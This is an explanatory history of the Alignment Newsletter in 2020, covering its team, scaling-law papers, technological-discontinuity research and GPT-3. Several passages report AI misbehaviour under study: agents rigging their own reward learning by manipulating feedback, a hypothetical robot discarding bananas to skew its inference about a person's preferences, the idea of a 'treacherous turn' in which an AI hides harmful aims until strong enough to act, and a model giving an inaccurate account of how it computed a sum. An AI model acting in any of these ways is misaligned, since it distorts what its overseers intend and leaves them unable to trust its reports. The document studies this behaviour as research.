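# The Alignment Newsletter in 2020: GPT-3, scaling laws and timelines reports

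## How the newsletter worked and who wrote it

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. This is hard because people usually train a system on a measure that stands in for what they want, and a capable system can score well on that measure while doing something nobody wanted.

The Alignment Newsletter was an email digest of AI alignment research. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test recipient. The idea came from a CHAI seminar, where someone suggested that members take turns collecting new papers for one another. Shah already kept such a list and volunteered to do the whole job (*Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah 2019). He tested the format on colleagues for just under two months before going public.

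Each issue grouped recent papers, blog posts and talks under headings such as interpretability or reinforcement learning. A full entry had a summary followed by an opinion credited to its writer. Shah thought the opinions were "probably the key feature of the newsletter" because people write papers about ideas they already consider important, so a judgement from someone who did not do the work helps readers put the result in context. He aimed to make the longer summaries more useful to read than the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion. Each issue opened with highlights, the items he most wanted other alignment researchers to know about, and he later advised busy readers to read only those.

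Every summary also went into a public spreadsheet. Shah liked to say that the spreadsheet was the real product and the weekly email was a log of changes to it. He used the spreadsheet himself a couple of times a week to look up what he had thought of a paper. Robert Miles read the issues aloud for the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. In March 2020 the email got a new design, which broke up what Shah had called a "giant wall of text".

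From the start, Shah kept strong criticism out of the public newsletter and put it in a private version for CHAI. He gave several reasons in the *One Year Retrospective*. The most concrete was that when he disliked a piece of work, he expected with about 90% probability to think better of it after talking to its authors. He also worried that much of a small field might come to believe something merely because it had appeared in the newsletter. He admitted that by not saying everything he believed, he was more likely to leave a wrong impression. A polite opinion in a 2020 issue is therefore weak evidence that Shah rated the work highly.

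### A team that grew and then shrank

Shah wrote alone until September 2018, when Richard Ngo volunteered to contribute summaries. Dan Hendrycks joined soon after to cover robustness and uncertainty. Still, the newsletter came out only every other week during the summer of 2019, and by 21 August Shah had a backlog of more than 100 articles. That day he advertised for help in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2019). He was looking for people likely to write at least 20 summaries each, four of them in the first month, possibly for pay. He also wanted a wider range of opinions because, he wrote, he had developed "idiosyncratic beliefs" and had become worse at reading a post from its author's point of view.

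Rohin Shah took on six summarizers. On 28 September, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported that the newsletter had eight active summarizers and a formal application process, and that everyone who helped could choose to be paid. Georg Arndt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute took over as publisher, and Sawyer Bernath of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative began helping with publishing and organization. The newsletter resumed weekly issues.

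Alignment research was growing, and the "summarized by" tags on the newsletter's entries show roughly whether its team kept growing too in 2020. The tags show only first names.

| Issue | Date | Summaries by Shah | Summaries by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| #87 | February 2020 | 1 | 4 (Asya 2, Nicholas 1, Sudhanshu 1) |
| #100 | May 2020 | 4 | 6 (Robert 2, Nicholas 2, Flo 1, Zach 1) |
| #105 | June 2020 | 7 | 2 (Nicholas 1, Zach 1) |

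Contributors wrote substantive parts of the newsletter. In issue #87, Nicholas summarized the paper by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size, data and computation. Issue #105 has two opinions on its lead item, one by Nicholas and one by Shah.

Three issues are a small sample, and the mix of writers in any one week depends on who has finished something, but Shah described the same drift in April 2021. He had nine other contributors in theory, but more than half had stopped writing summaries, the rest wrote them only occasionally, and he was again producing most of the content.

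Shah did not regard the recruitment as a failure. The new writers had restored the weekly schedule and saved him time, and training them had been easier than he expected. Keeping the arrangement going would have meant finding new people periodically, and he chose not to because by then he wanted to write a different kind of newsletter. Early on, his views on alignment had seemed to change wildly every couple of months. Some time after April 2019 they settled, and he began to select works by how well they fitted his own understanding of the problem. He covered fewer works per issue and explained each at greater length. Some topics got a whole issue, including Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines in #121. The volume of alignment research was growing at the same time, and Shah conceded that the newsletter had become a worse overview of the field.

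One of his arguments for recruiting in 2019 was that it would bring a diversity of opinions, but this mostly did not happen. The later 2020 issues largely reflect what one well-read researcher found worth explaining, so a paper's absence from them is weak evidence of how the rest of the field received it.

### Readers, and doubts about them

The newsletter grew from 889 subscribers in April 2019 to 2,443 in April 2021. Over the same period, the share of recipients who opened a typical issue fell from just over 50% to about 39%, though the number of opens rose from roughly 450 to 950. The share who clicked a link fell from 10–15% to around 4%. Shah was not very worried by this, partly because longer summaries give readers less reason to open the original.

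He was puzzled about who his subscribers were, because the list was far larger than the 100 to 200 researchers he estimated were working on AI safety, including strategy and policy, in 2019. He looked up 25 subscribers chosen at random. Six were researchers with no publicly visible interest in existential risk, he could not easily find another five, and only four belonged to what he called the "x-risk community". The rest were a mixture of students, startup people, sympathetic AI researchers and interested outsiders.

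He was also unsure of the newsletter's value. Each issue took him about 15 hours, and he estimated that he would otherwise have spent 300 to 400 of the first year's hours on something else. He hoped the newsletter would help specialists learn about work outside their own area and let newcomers train themselves without a mentor, but he had little evidence of either. Excluding one colleague at CHAI, readers commented on the content perhaps once every three or four weeks. Readers did thank him, and his *One Year Retrospective* concludes that the newsletter was probably worth the time, with a "non-negligible chance" that he would change his mind if he understood the benefits better. He was just as uncertain two years later.

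In 2021 he warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He highlighted work that other researchers would gain from hearing about, which was not necessarily the work most important to the world. He gave the example of steady progress on a known problem, such as learning from human feedback, which could be very important but still not worth including in the newsletter.

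### Issue #100

The hundredth issue appeared in May 2020 under the title "What might go wrong if you learn a reward function while acting". It marks the occasion with a single line, "Newsletter #100 (!!)", followed by its highlight, a paper by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act so as to maximize a number called the reward. Writing a reward function that captures what people want is hard, so researchers often have the agent learn one from human feedback. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when the agent learns the reward function and maximizes it at the same time. The agent can then get a higher score by manipulating the feedback so that it learns an easier goal.

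They defined two properties that a safe learning process should have. A process is *unriggable* if, at every point, the reward function that the agent can expect to end up with is the same whatever it does next. It may still learn, but it cannot push the average result in a direction it prefers. The stronger property is *uninfluenceable*. Here the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's experience serves as evidence about those facts. Formally, the process must satisfy

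$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

where $R$ is a reward function, $h$ the complete history of actions and observations, $\rho$ the learning process, $\mu$ a possible environment, $\xi$ the agent's prior beliefs about environments, and $\eta$ a rule that says which reward function is right in which environment. The agent's choices appear only inside $h$. They can change what it finds out about $\mu$, but they have no effect on $\eta$.

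The paper's running example is a child choosing between two careers. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 under one reward function, and being a doctor gives a reward of 1 under another. The child can ask one parent which career is right and takes the answer as final. If the parents are certain to agree and either answer is equally likely, asking reveals a fact that was already settled, and the process is uninfluenceable. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, which is a simple case of rigging.

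In a case between these, each parent's answer is an independent coin flip. The process is unriggable because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career still depends on whom the child asks. It isn't settled beforehand, so the process is not uninfluenceable.

Rigging can also waste reward. Suppose the child who knows that the parents disagree now gets a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. Asking her yields 10 − 1 = 9 on the banker's reward function, while asking the father yields 1 on the doctor's, so the child asks the mother. But asking the father would have been better on either reward function alone (10 against 9 on the banker's, and 1 against 0 on the doctor's). The child has given up reward on both in order to choose which one applies. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable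 process never does this, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions would make an agent do it.

They then trained agents on a small grid containing the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent learned not to ask, because it could count the money at half value as long as it didn't know their answer. This gave it a nominal score of 4.9, but its score on the doctor's reward function was −0.1. The comparison agent used a repair that works for any learning process, which is to fix one policy in advance and define the right reward function as whatever the process would have concluded had the agent followed that policy. In the experiments, the policy was to walk to the mother. This agent already knew what she would say, so it fetched the stethoscope and scored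 0.9.

The drawback of this repair is that someone must choose the reference policy, and when the parents disagree, the mother is right only because the authors stipulated it. They also acknowledged that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants to keep correcting an agent's goal therefore cannot simply demand unriggability as well, and the paper leaves open whether some "almost unriggable" compromise exists.

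Shah's summary in Alignment Newsletter #100 replaces the careers example with one about a student who wants a late deadline. She expects the teacher to name a day this week, so she asks whether the project is due next week or the week after. In his opinion on the paper, Shah wrote that the problem can arise even when the goal is unambiguous, if the agent's rule for updating its beliefs is imperfect. In his example, Alice prefers apples to bananas, and a robot that finds apples easier to grip infers her taste from what she eats. The robot will learn to throw the bananas away, watch her eat an apple, and conclude that she prefers apples. That conclusion is true, but the robot would have reached it even if she preferred bananas. Shah thought that most reward-learning methods of the time would fail like this under a powerful enough optimizer, because they trained the robot's behaviour without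 training its update rule. He preferred assistance games, in which the agent tries to maximize a reward that it does not know, and so benefits from gathering good information about it. He added that even assistance games can go wrong if the designer gets the prior or the update rule wrong.

Other opinions in the issue are shorter and sometimes personal. One entry covers a method for training AI players of the cooperative card game Hanabi without human data. These players averaged 15.75 points out of 25 when playing with non-expert humans. Shah called this "quite a healthy score", noting that he gets around 17 to 22 when he plays with newcomers.

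### The end of the newsletter

The newsletter kept gaining subscribers after 2020, and the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page listed over 2,600 in May 2022. By then Shah had moved to DeepMind and several months had passed without an issue. He apologized in Alignment Newsletter #172 that July, writing that he had been busy and "also a bit tired of writing it", and that he could no longer promise to publish weekly. Every item in that issue was his own. The last issue, #173, followed the same month and covered recent language-model results from DeepMind. Miles's recording of it is dated 21 July 2022.

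## Scaling laws and studies of past progress, January to May

### Four optimists

In 2019 AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, interviewed researchers who were relatively optimistic about the safety of advanced AI. Alignment Newsletter #80, a special edition published on 2 January 2020, covers four of these interviews, with Paul Christiano of OpenAI, the economist Robin Hanson, Shah himself, and Adam Gleave, then a PhD student at CHAI. Shah wrote all four summaries and opinions. In his opinion on his own interview, he regretted not having made clearer where his optimism came from.

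The issue's title is "Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists". Longtermists are people who give great weight to the long-run future. Shah identified three reasons for optimism that the interviewees shared. They found the traditional arguments for catastrophe unconvincing and thought a sudden jump in AI capabilities unlikely. They expected the problem to get easier once researchers had powerful systems to study, and they expected ordinary machine learning researchers to work on it as evidence accumulated. AI Impacts had sought out optimists, so the interviewees' agreement is weak evidence of what the field as a whole believed.

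Shah estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by longtermists. He was optimistic mostly because he believed that machine learning researchers would see warning signs and not ignore them, and that the arguments for catastrophe were not conclusive. His biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers was that he thought gradual progress was much more likely than a sudden jump. If capabilities did jump, he put the chance of doom at 70%, but he had very little confidence in this number because he was so confused about what such a world would look like.

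Christiano estimated that AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve that loss. He began with a low prior, because if many things each destroyed a tenth of the future's value, there would be hardly any left. He then considered the argument for doom, in which an AI system that wanted to harm people might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed (a "treacherous turn"), so developers could not screen it out by watching its behaviour. They also have no precise definition of "doing the right thing" to select for. Christiano found this argument plausible but thought it could fail in many places. There might be no problem, a little effort might fix it, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems.

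He didn't think the lack of a solution in 2020 was much evidence that alignment was hard, since researchers usually solve clean algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible. Shah doubted that alignment was a clean problem. Nobody had stated it formally without using intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something".

Hanson expected human-level AI to take centuries because progress in most fields is incremental. He thought a hundred or so people were enough to monitor the risk and that most effort spent before anyone had a concrete design would be wasted. Shah agreed with nearly all of this. But he thought that people are versatile because of a few underlying abilities, such as learning from a culture, and that almost every task needs these at close to human level. If so, AI could improve smoothly at those abilities and still overtake people at many tasks at about the same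 time.

Gleave gave a 10–20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would come from small variations on existing techniques with vastly more data and compute. Shah put the chance at about 30%.

The post drew 95 comments, and several readers criticized Christiano's prior. One compared it to falling from a 90-storey building, where most of the expected value is in the worlds with a net below, but you will almost certainly hit the ground. A defender of the prior replied that worlds without many such dangers could hold 10,000 times as much value as worlds with them, so people should act as if they live in a safer one. The critics were right that this doesn't make catastrophe less probable, though it may be a good rule for choosing what to work on.

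One reader also challenged Shah's confidence in machine learning researchers, describing how a popular kind of image generator produced compelling pictures but left out entire classes of image. Researchers took a while to notice, and then patched the problem without solving it. The reader also cited the official report on an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. Engineers had worked around the car's inability to tell a dangerous situation from a safe one. Shah conceded that the Uber case was evidence against him, but he still expected a different reaction if people believed AGI was near and saw a system knowingly do something its developers didn't want. The reader answered that an accident frightening enough to change the field's habits might come only just before one that nobody could recover from, or might not come in time.

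Another commenter objected that continuous progress can still be fast, so researchers might settle on a flawed alignment method, watch it fail over a couple of years and have no time to develop another. Shah accepted this and said such scenarios were why his estimate was 90% rather than 95% or 99%.

A long exchange also covered whether one enormous computer search could jump straight to AGI. Shah asked why a $1 billion search would succeed if a $100 million search had come nowhere close. He suspected that extrapolating past progress in deep learning would work reasonably well if progress were plotted against compute, but badly if it were plotted against calendar years.

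### Measuring what scale buys

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements of this kind for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. These models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a model gives probability $p$ to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$. The researchers averaged this loss over text the model had not seen. An average loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token.

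They trained Transformers, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, on about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, leaving out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers and back. They also varied the amount of training data, from 22 million tokens up to the full set. Three power laws fitted the results:

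$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095},\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $C$ the training compute, assuming it is split optimally between model size and training time. $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ are fitted constants. Each formula holds only while nothing else limits the model. For example, using ten times as many parameters cuts the loss by about 16%, since $10^{-0.076}\approx 0.84$.

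| What increases | Exponent | Cut in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Training data | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

By the first formula, a model with 46 million parameters has a loss of about 3.0, and one with 460 million has a loss of about 2.5. The typical probability of the right token rises from 5% to 8%. This is a modest gain for a tenfold increase in parameters, but the relationship held over six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute, with no sign of levelling off at the largest scales.

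Kaplan and colleagues knew the trend had to level off somewhere, since no model can predict text perfectly. Their formulas also conflict at very roughly a trillion parameters, where the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law permits for the amount of text such a training run would use.

The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A wide network with only 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers and a similar number of parameters.

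The most practical finding was about how to use a fixed amount of compute. Larger models learned more from each token, so Kaplan and colleagues advised training a very large model and stopping while its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Given 10 times the compute, they recommended making the model about 5 times larger and using only about twice as much data.

Nicholas, who summarized the paper for Alignment Newsletter #87, wrote that it made him "very optimistic about improvements in language modelling", because the power laws implied that models could keep improving just by growing. He was wary of drawing conclusions about AGI, or even about other narrow kinds of AI, and wanted to see whether similar results held for vision, audio and reinforcement learning. OpenAI studied part of that question later in the year. His caution was also reasonable because the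 formulas predict loss, and nobody could tell from a model's loss which tasks it could do.

In the same issue, Shah summarizes an earlier paper, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, in which Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues studied image classifiers as well as language models. They too found that smooth power laws predicted the effect of model size and dataset size, and that it hardly mattered whether a network grew wider or deeper. They did not look for a power law in compute. Because two groups had independently found much the same pattern, it was less likely to be a quirk of OpenAI's setup.

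Building much larger models was also becoming easier. Developers commonly split training data across many processors, but each processor had to hold a complete copy of the model, and models with billions of parameters no longer fit. Microsoft's ZeRO divides the model's stored data among the processors instead, so with 64 processors, each needs about one sixty-fourth of the memory. Microsoft released ZeRO in a library called DeepSpeed, which it used to train a language model with 17 billion parameters. Asya, who wrote the newsletter's entry, thought the technique was significant but fairly simple, which she took as a hint that there were other easy gains to be made. She also thought people might not use it heavily until models got bigger. In May, OpenAI announced a model ten times the size of Microsoft's.

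### The 2022 correction

The power laws held up better than the advice on how large to make models and how much text to train them on. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text.

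One of their three methods was to fit a single formula to all the runs:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little data. Training compute $C$ is roughly $6ND$, so for a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Under that constraint, the model size that minimizes loss grows roughly as $C^{0.46}$. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.49 and 0.50, while Kaplan and colleagues found 0.73.

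Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 3 times the parameters and 3 times the data for 10 times the compute. With 100 times the compute, the model would be about 10 times larger under their rule and nearly 30 times larger under the older rule.

To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests, including a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.5% against Gopher's 60%. Because it was smaller, it also needed less compute to run.

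Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier result on the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of different lengths, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. When Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both sets of results in 2024, they found that correcting the schedule was not essential to getting Hoffmann and colleagues' result. They traced the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues had counted the compute in a network's last layer, how long they had taken to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and their failure to tune other settings for each model size.

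### Jumps in the history of technology

Shah was much more worried about a world in which AI capabilities jumped, and a smooth loss curve was only indirect evidence that they would not. AI Impacts had been looking for evidence in the history of other technologies, and its research question became the title of issue #97 in April: "Are there historical examples of large, robust discontinuities?"

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) measured a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. In its example, a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new invention reaches 800. That is 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it amounted to at least a century of progress, and "robust" if, in the researchers'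 judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly did not fit it.

Katja Grace (2020) reported results for 38 trends in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities, and 53 others produced smaller or less certain ones. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large, robust discontinuity.

The George Washington Bridge is one of the ten. According to *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020), the record span for a suspension bridge grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken over 130 years at the old rate. The jump to nuclear weapons was much bigger. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear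 weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, a discontinuity equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times faster than the fastest passenger liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years by then, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly the whole distance. Grace saw the same pattern in intercontinental missiles, and thought that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. The pattern also resembles Shah's worry about AI abilities, that steady improvement could cross a threshold and cause a sudden rise in a broader measure.

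The size of some jumps depends on how one extends the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But the sizes of British warships, which AI Impacts used for comparison, fitted an accelerating curve better, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

Grace concluded that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any given year, but these events accounted for about 14% of all the progress. AI Impacts had chosen trends where it suspected jumps, so these rates are better treated as upper limits for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate survey in which 12 of 50 technologies had a "big" discontinuity. Its author guessed that a third of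 those, or 8% of the sample, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

For AI, this makes a sudden jump possible but not the default. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written before the historical study was complete, gave a low starting probability and called the arguments that AGI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". The finished study is a reason to raise that starting probability somewhat. But Grace found more jumps in secondary features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well a technology did its main job. Neither AI trend in the study had a jump of even ten years. Chess programs improved so evenly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network whose win in a 2012 image-labelling contest set off the deep learning boom, was only a few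 years ahead of a very short trend.

AlexNet also shows a weakness of the measure in a fast-moving field. If an ability doubles every year, a ten-year discontinuity requires a thousandfold jump, so AI could change the world very quickly without producing one. Grace also found that sharp changes in a trend's growth rate very often came with a discontinuity, so a jump in AI might be a sign of faster progress to come.

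### Doing more with less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, published in May 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute the same result needs as methods improve. Kaplan and colleagues had studied how results improve with more compute. Hernandez and Brown retrained image classifiers developed after AlexNet and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

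By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet's result than AlexNet had needed in 2012, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares this with Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, which would have cut costs by a factor of 11 over the same period. If both trends held, AlexNet's result would have become nearly 500 times cheaper to reproduce, because the two gains multiply. For comparison, OpenAI gave doubling times of 10 months for DNA sequencing and 6 years for solar energy.

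Issue #99 was named after the study, "Doubling times for the efficiency of AI algorithms", and Ajeya Cotra drew on the estimate for her timelines report later that year. The estimate was weak evidence for a general rate because it came from one benchmark in a field that had attracted heavy investment. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later used about a hundred image models and found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every 9 months. The 95% interval ran from 4 to 25 months, which includes the OpenAI figure.

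Most estimates for language models show faster progress than the 2020 estimate, which works out at 1.7 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay heavily revised in February 2026, collects three. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about 3 times a year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about 4 times. The essay disputes some of the newer figures, although they appear to agree.

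Other estimates are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from December 2025, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about alignment. Different ways of averaging the data gave 16-fold and 60-fold reductions a year, and the author expected about a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

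Part of the gap between the 2020 estimate and current ones may come from what counts as progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and includes gains from better training data. Hernandez and Brown trained every network on the same photographs, so their 16-month estimate excludes those gains.

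## GPT-3 and wider scaling laws, June to November

### A new task in the prompt

OpenAI overtook Microsoft in May 2020 with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how it was built and tested.

Alignment Newsletter #102 highlighted the GPT-3 paper in early June. Its other highlight was MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger's list of eleven complete proposals for building safe advanced AI. Hubinger asked whether each proposal trained for the right goal, whether the resulting system would pursue that goal, and whether the proposal could compete with less careful methods.

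Apart from its size, GPT-3 differed little from OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Shah explained that the larger model was still interesting because it might pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it to continue. Text is so varied that a model can predict it well only by learning to adapt to what it is reading. For example, after several English sentences, each followed by a French translation, the best prediction after the next English sentence is its translation.

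In one test, the prompt defined a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal from Tanzania and gave an example sentence using the word. It then defined doing a "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, and left GPT-3 to write the example sentence. GPT-3 wrote about a game of tag in which the narrator's little sister got excited and "started doing these crazy farduddles".

Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning. The usual method at the time was finetuning, in which developers train a language model further on a single task, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Finetuning changes the model's parameters, and developers have to collect new examples for every task. The model may also learn accidental patterns in those examples and do badly on anything different. Few-shot learning leaves the parameters unchanged and uses only as many examples as fit in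 the prompt, usually 10 to 100 for GPT-3.

The number of examples mattered much more for some tasks than for others:

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove symbols inserted into a word | 8% | 45% | 67% |
| Unscramble a word (first and last two letters in place) | 9% | 26% | 40% |
| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Trivia questions | 64% | 68% | 71% |
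| Word analogies from the SAT | 54% | 59% | 65% |

The word puzzles are the best evidence that GPT-3 learned something from the prompt, because such puzzles are probably rare in web text and it could hardly solve them without examples. On trivia, it beat every finetuned system that also answered without looking things up. College applicants had averaged 57% on the analogies. GPT-3 did badly on a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another. The smaller models did no better than guessing, and GPT-3 closed a little under half the gap between guessing and the best finetuned system.

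A bug in OpenAI's filtering left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead recalculated each score using only questions that did not overlap with the training text. Most scores hardly changed, even though more than half the questions were suspect in a quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers marked two results with an asterisk and dropped several tests that were almost entirely in the training data.

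"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reported a test in which about 80 people per model tried to tell short news articles written by the model from real ones. People were right 52% of the time with GPT-3's articles, barely better than chance, and 86% of the time with articles from a deliberately bad model. Even so, the threat analysts OpenAI consulted doubted that language models were yet worth a large investment for well-funded propagandists, partly because the output was hard to control.

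### How GPT-3 adds

Shah found the arithmetic results most striking. OpenAI trained eight versions of the model and gave each one 2,000 problems of each type, with worked examples in the prompt.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million to 6.7 billion (six models) | under 20% | under 10% |
| 13 billion | just over 50% | under 10% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80% |

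On five-digit sums, even the largest model was right only 9–10% of the time.

To check whether GPT-3 had memorized the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was computing the answers.

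Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned both arguments. One pointed out that forgetting to carry is the mistake to expect from a model that has memorized single-digit sums and applies them one column at a time. Another thought the search was too narrow, because a web page might mention that a 350-calorie breakfast has 200 calories from one food and 150 from another.

The first objection can't be the whole explanation. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, so a model that never carried would get at most about 55% of two-digit sums right. GPT-3 got all of them right, but it could still have been combining memorized pieces in some cleverer way.

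Shah wanted to know how the model was reasoning mechanistically, and by 2025 researchers could partly answer this for other models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum. Another had in effect memorized that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, which is not what it had done. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, found that three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by a kind of rotation, like adding hours on a clock face.

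So memorizing and calculating partly overlapped, at least in these models. Claude 3.5 Haiku used a memorized table of final digits as one step in a method that works for sums that were not in its training data. Neither study examined GPT-3 or explained why more examples in the prompt would improve its arithmetic.

### Shah's opinion and the sceptics

Shah posted a draft of his entry for comment before the issue went out. He had long heard people quietly suggest that ordinary training on a diverse enough set of tasks could produce general reasoning, and he called GPT-3 a "powerful demonstration" of this.

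Shah was less sure what GPT-3 meant for inner alignment, the worry among some alignment researchers that training could produce a network that pursues a goal of its own, possibly different from the one its developers trained it on. He thought GPT-3 was evidence that networks can learn to reason generally, but not that they learn to search for ways to achieve their own goals.

He was also puzzled that GPT-3 would need 50 examples of addition to identify the task. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) raised the same problem in the post *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, asking what the fiftieth example could rule out that the first 49 had not: "Trollish formal systems that look like addition 98% of the time?"

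OpenAI chose to give GPT-3 50 examples, but it needed far fewer for easy sums. With one example, it already got 99.6% of two-digit additions right. The puzzle does apply to harder sums, since its score on three-digit addition rose from about 66% with one example to 80% with 50.

nostalgebraist had other complaints. GPT-2 had been an advance because few people knew what a much larger model could do. By 2020 everyone knew, so GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2. The paper had dozens of graphs of performance against model size but only two of performance against the number of examples, and one of those was nearly flat after the first example. The invented words seemed to nostalgebraist one of the most remarkable tests, yet OpenAI had tried only five of them. Arithmetic was a poor test of learning from a prompt, because a model that had learned to add during training would need the examples only to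 recognize the task. A better test might have been a made-up arithmetic in which the plus sign meant something else.

One reader replied that the GPT-2 paper had predicted that larger models would become more general, and that GPT-3 had confirmed it. Another asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model of this size. nostalgebraist answered that existing trends would continue and that finetuning would stay well ahead on most tasks, which was roughly what happened. Few-shot scores had almost stopped improving by 175 billion parameters on many tasks, but were still rising on others, such as translation.

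nostalgebraist was right that the paper said little about how the learning worked. The forecast that people would always prefer finetuning as a practical tool has held up less well. Most people now use language models by writing to them in ordinary language. It is true, though, that developers first put those models through a great deal of further training, so few people use a raw text predictor like the GPT-3 of 2020.

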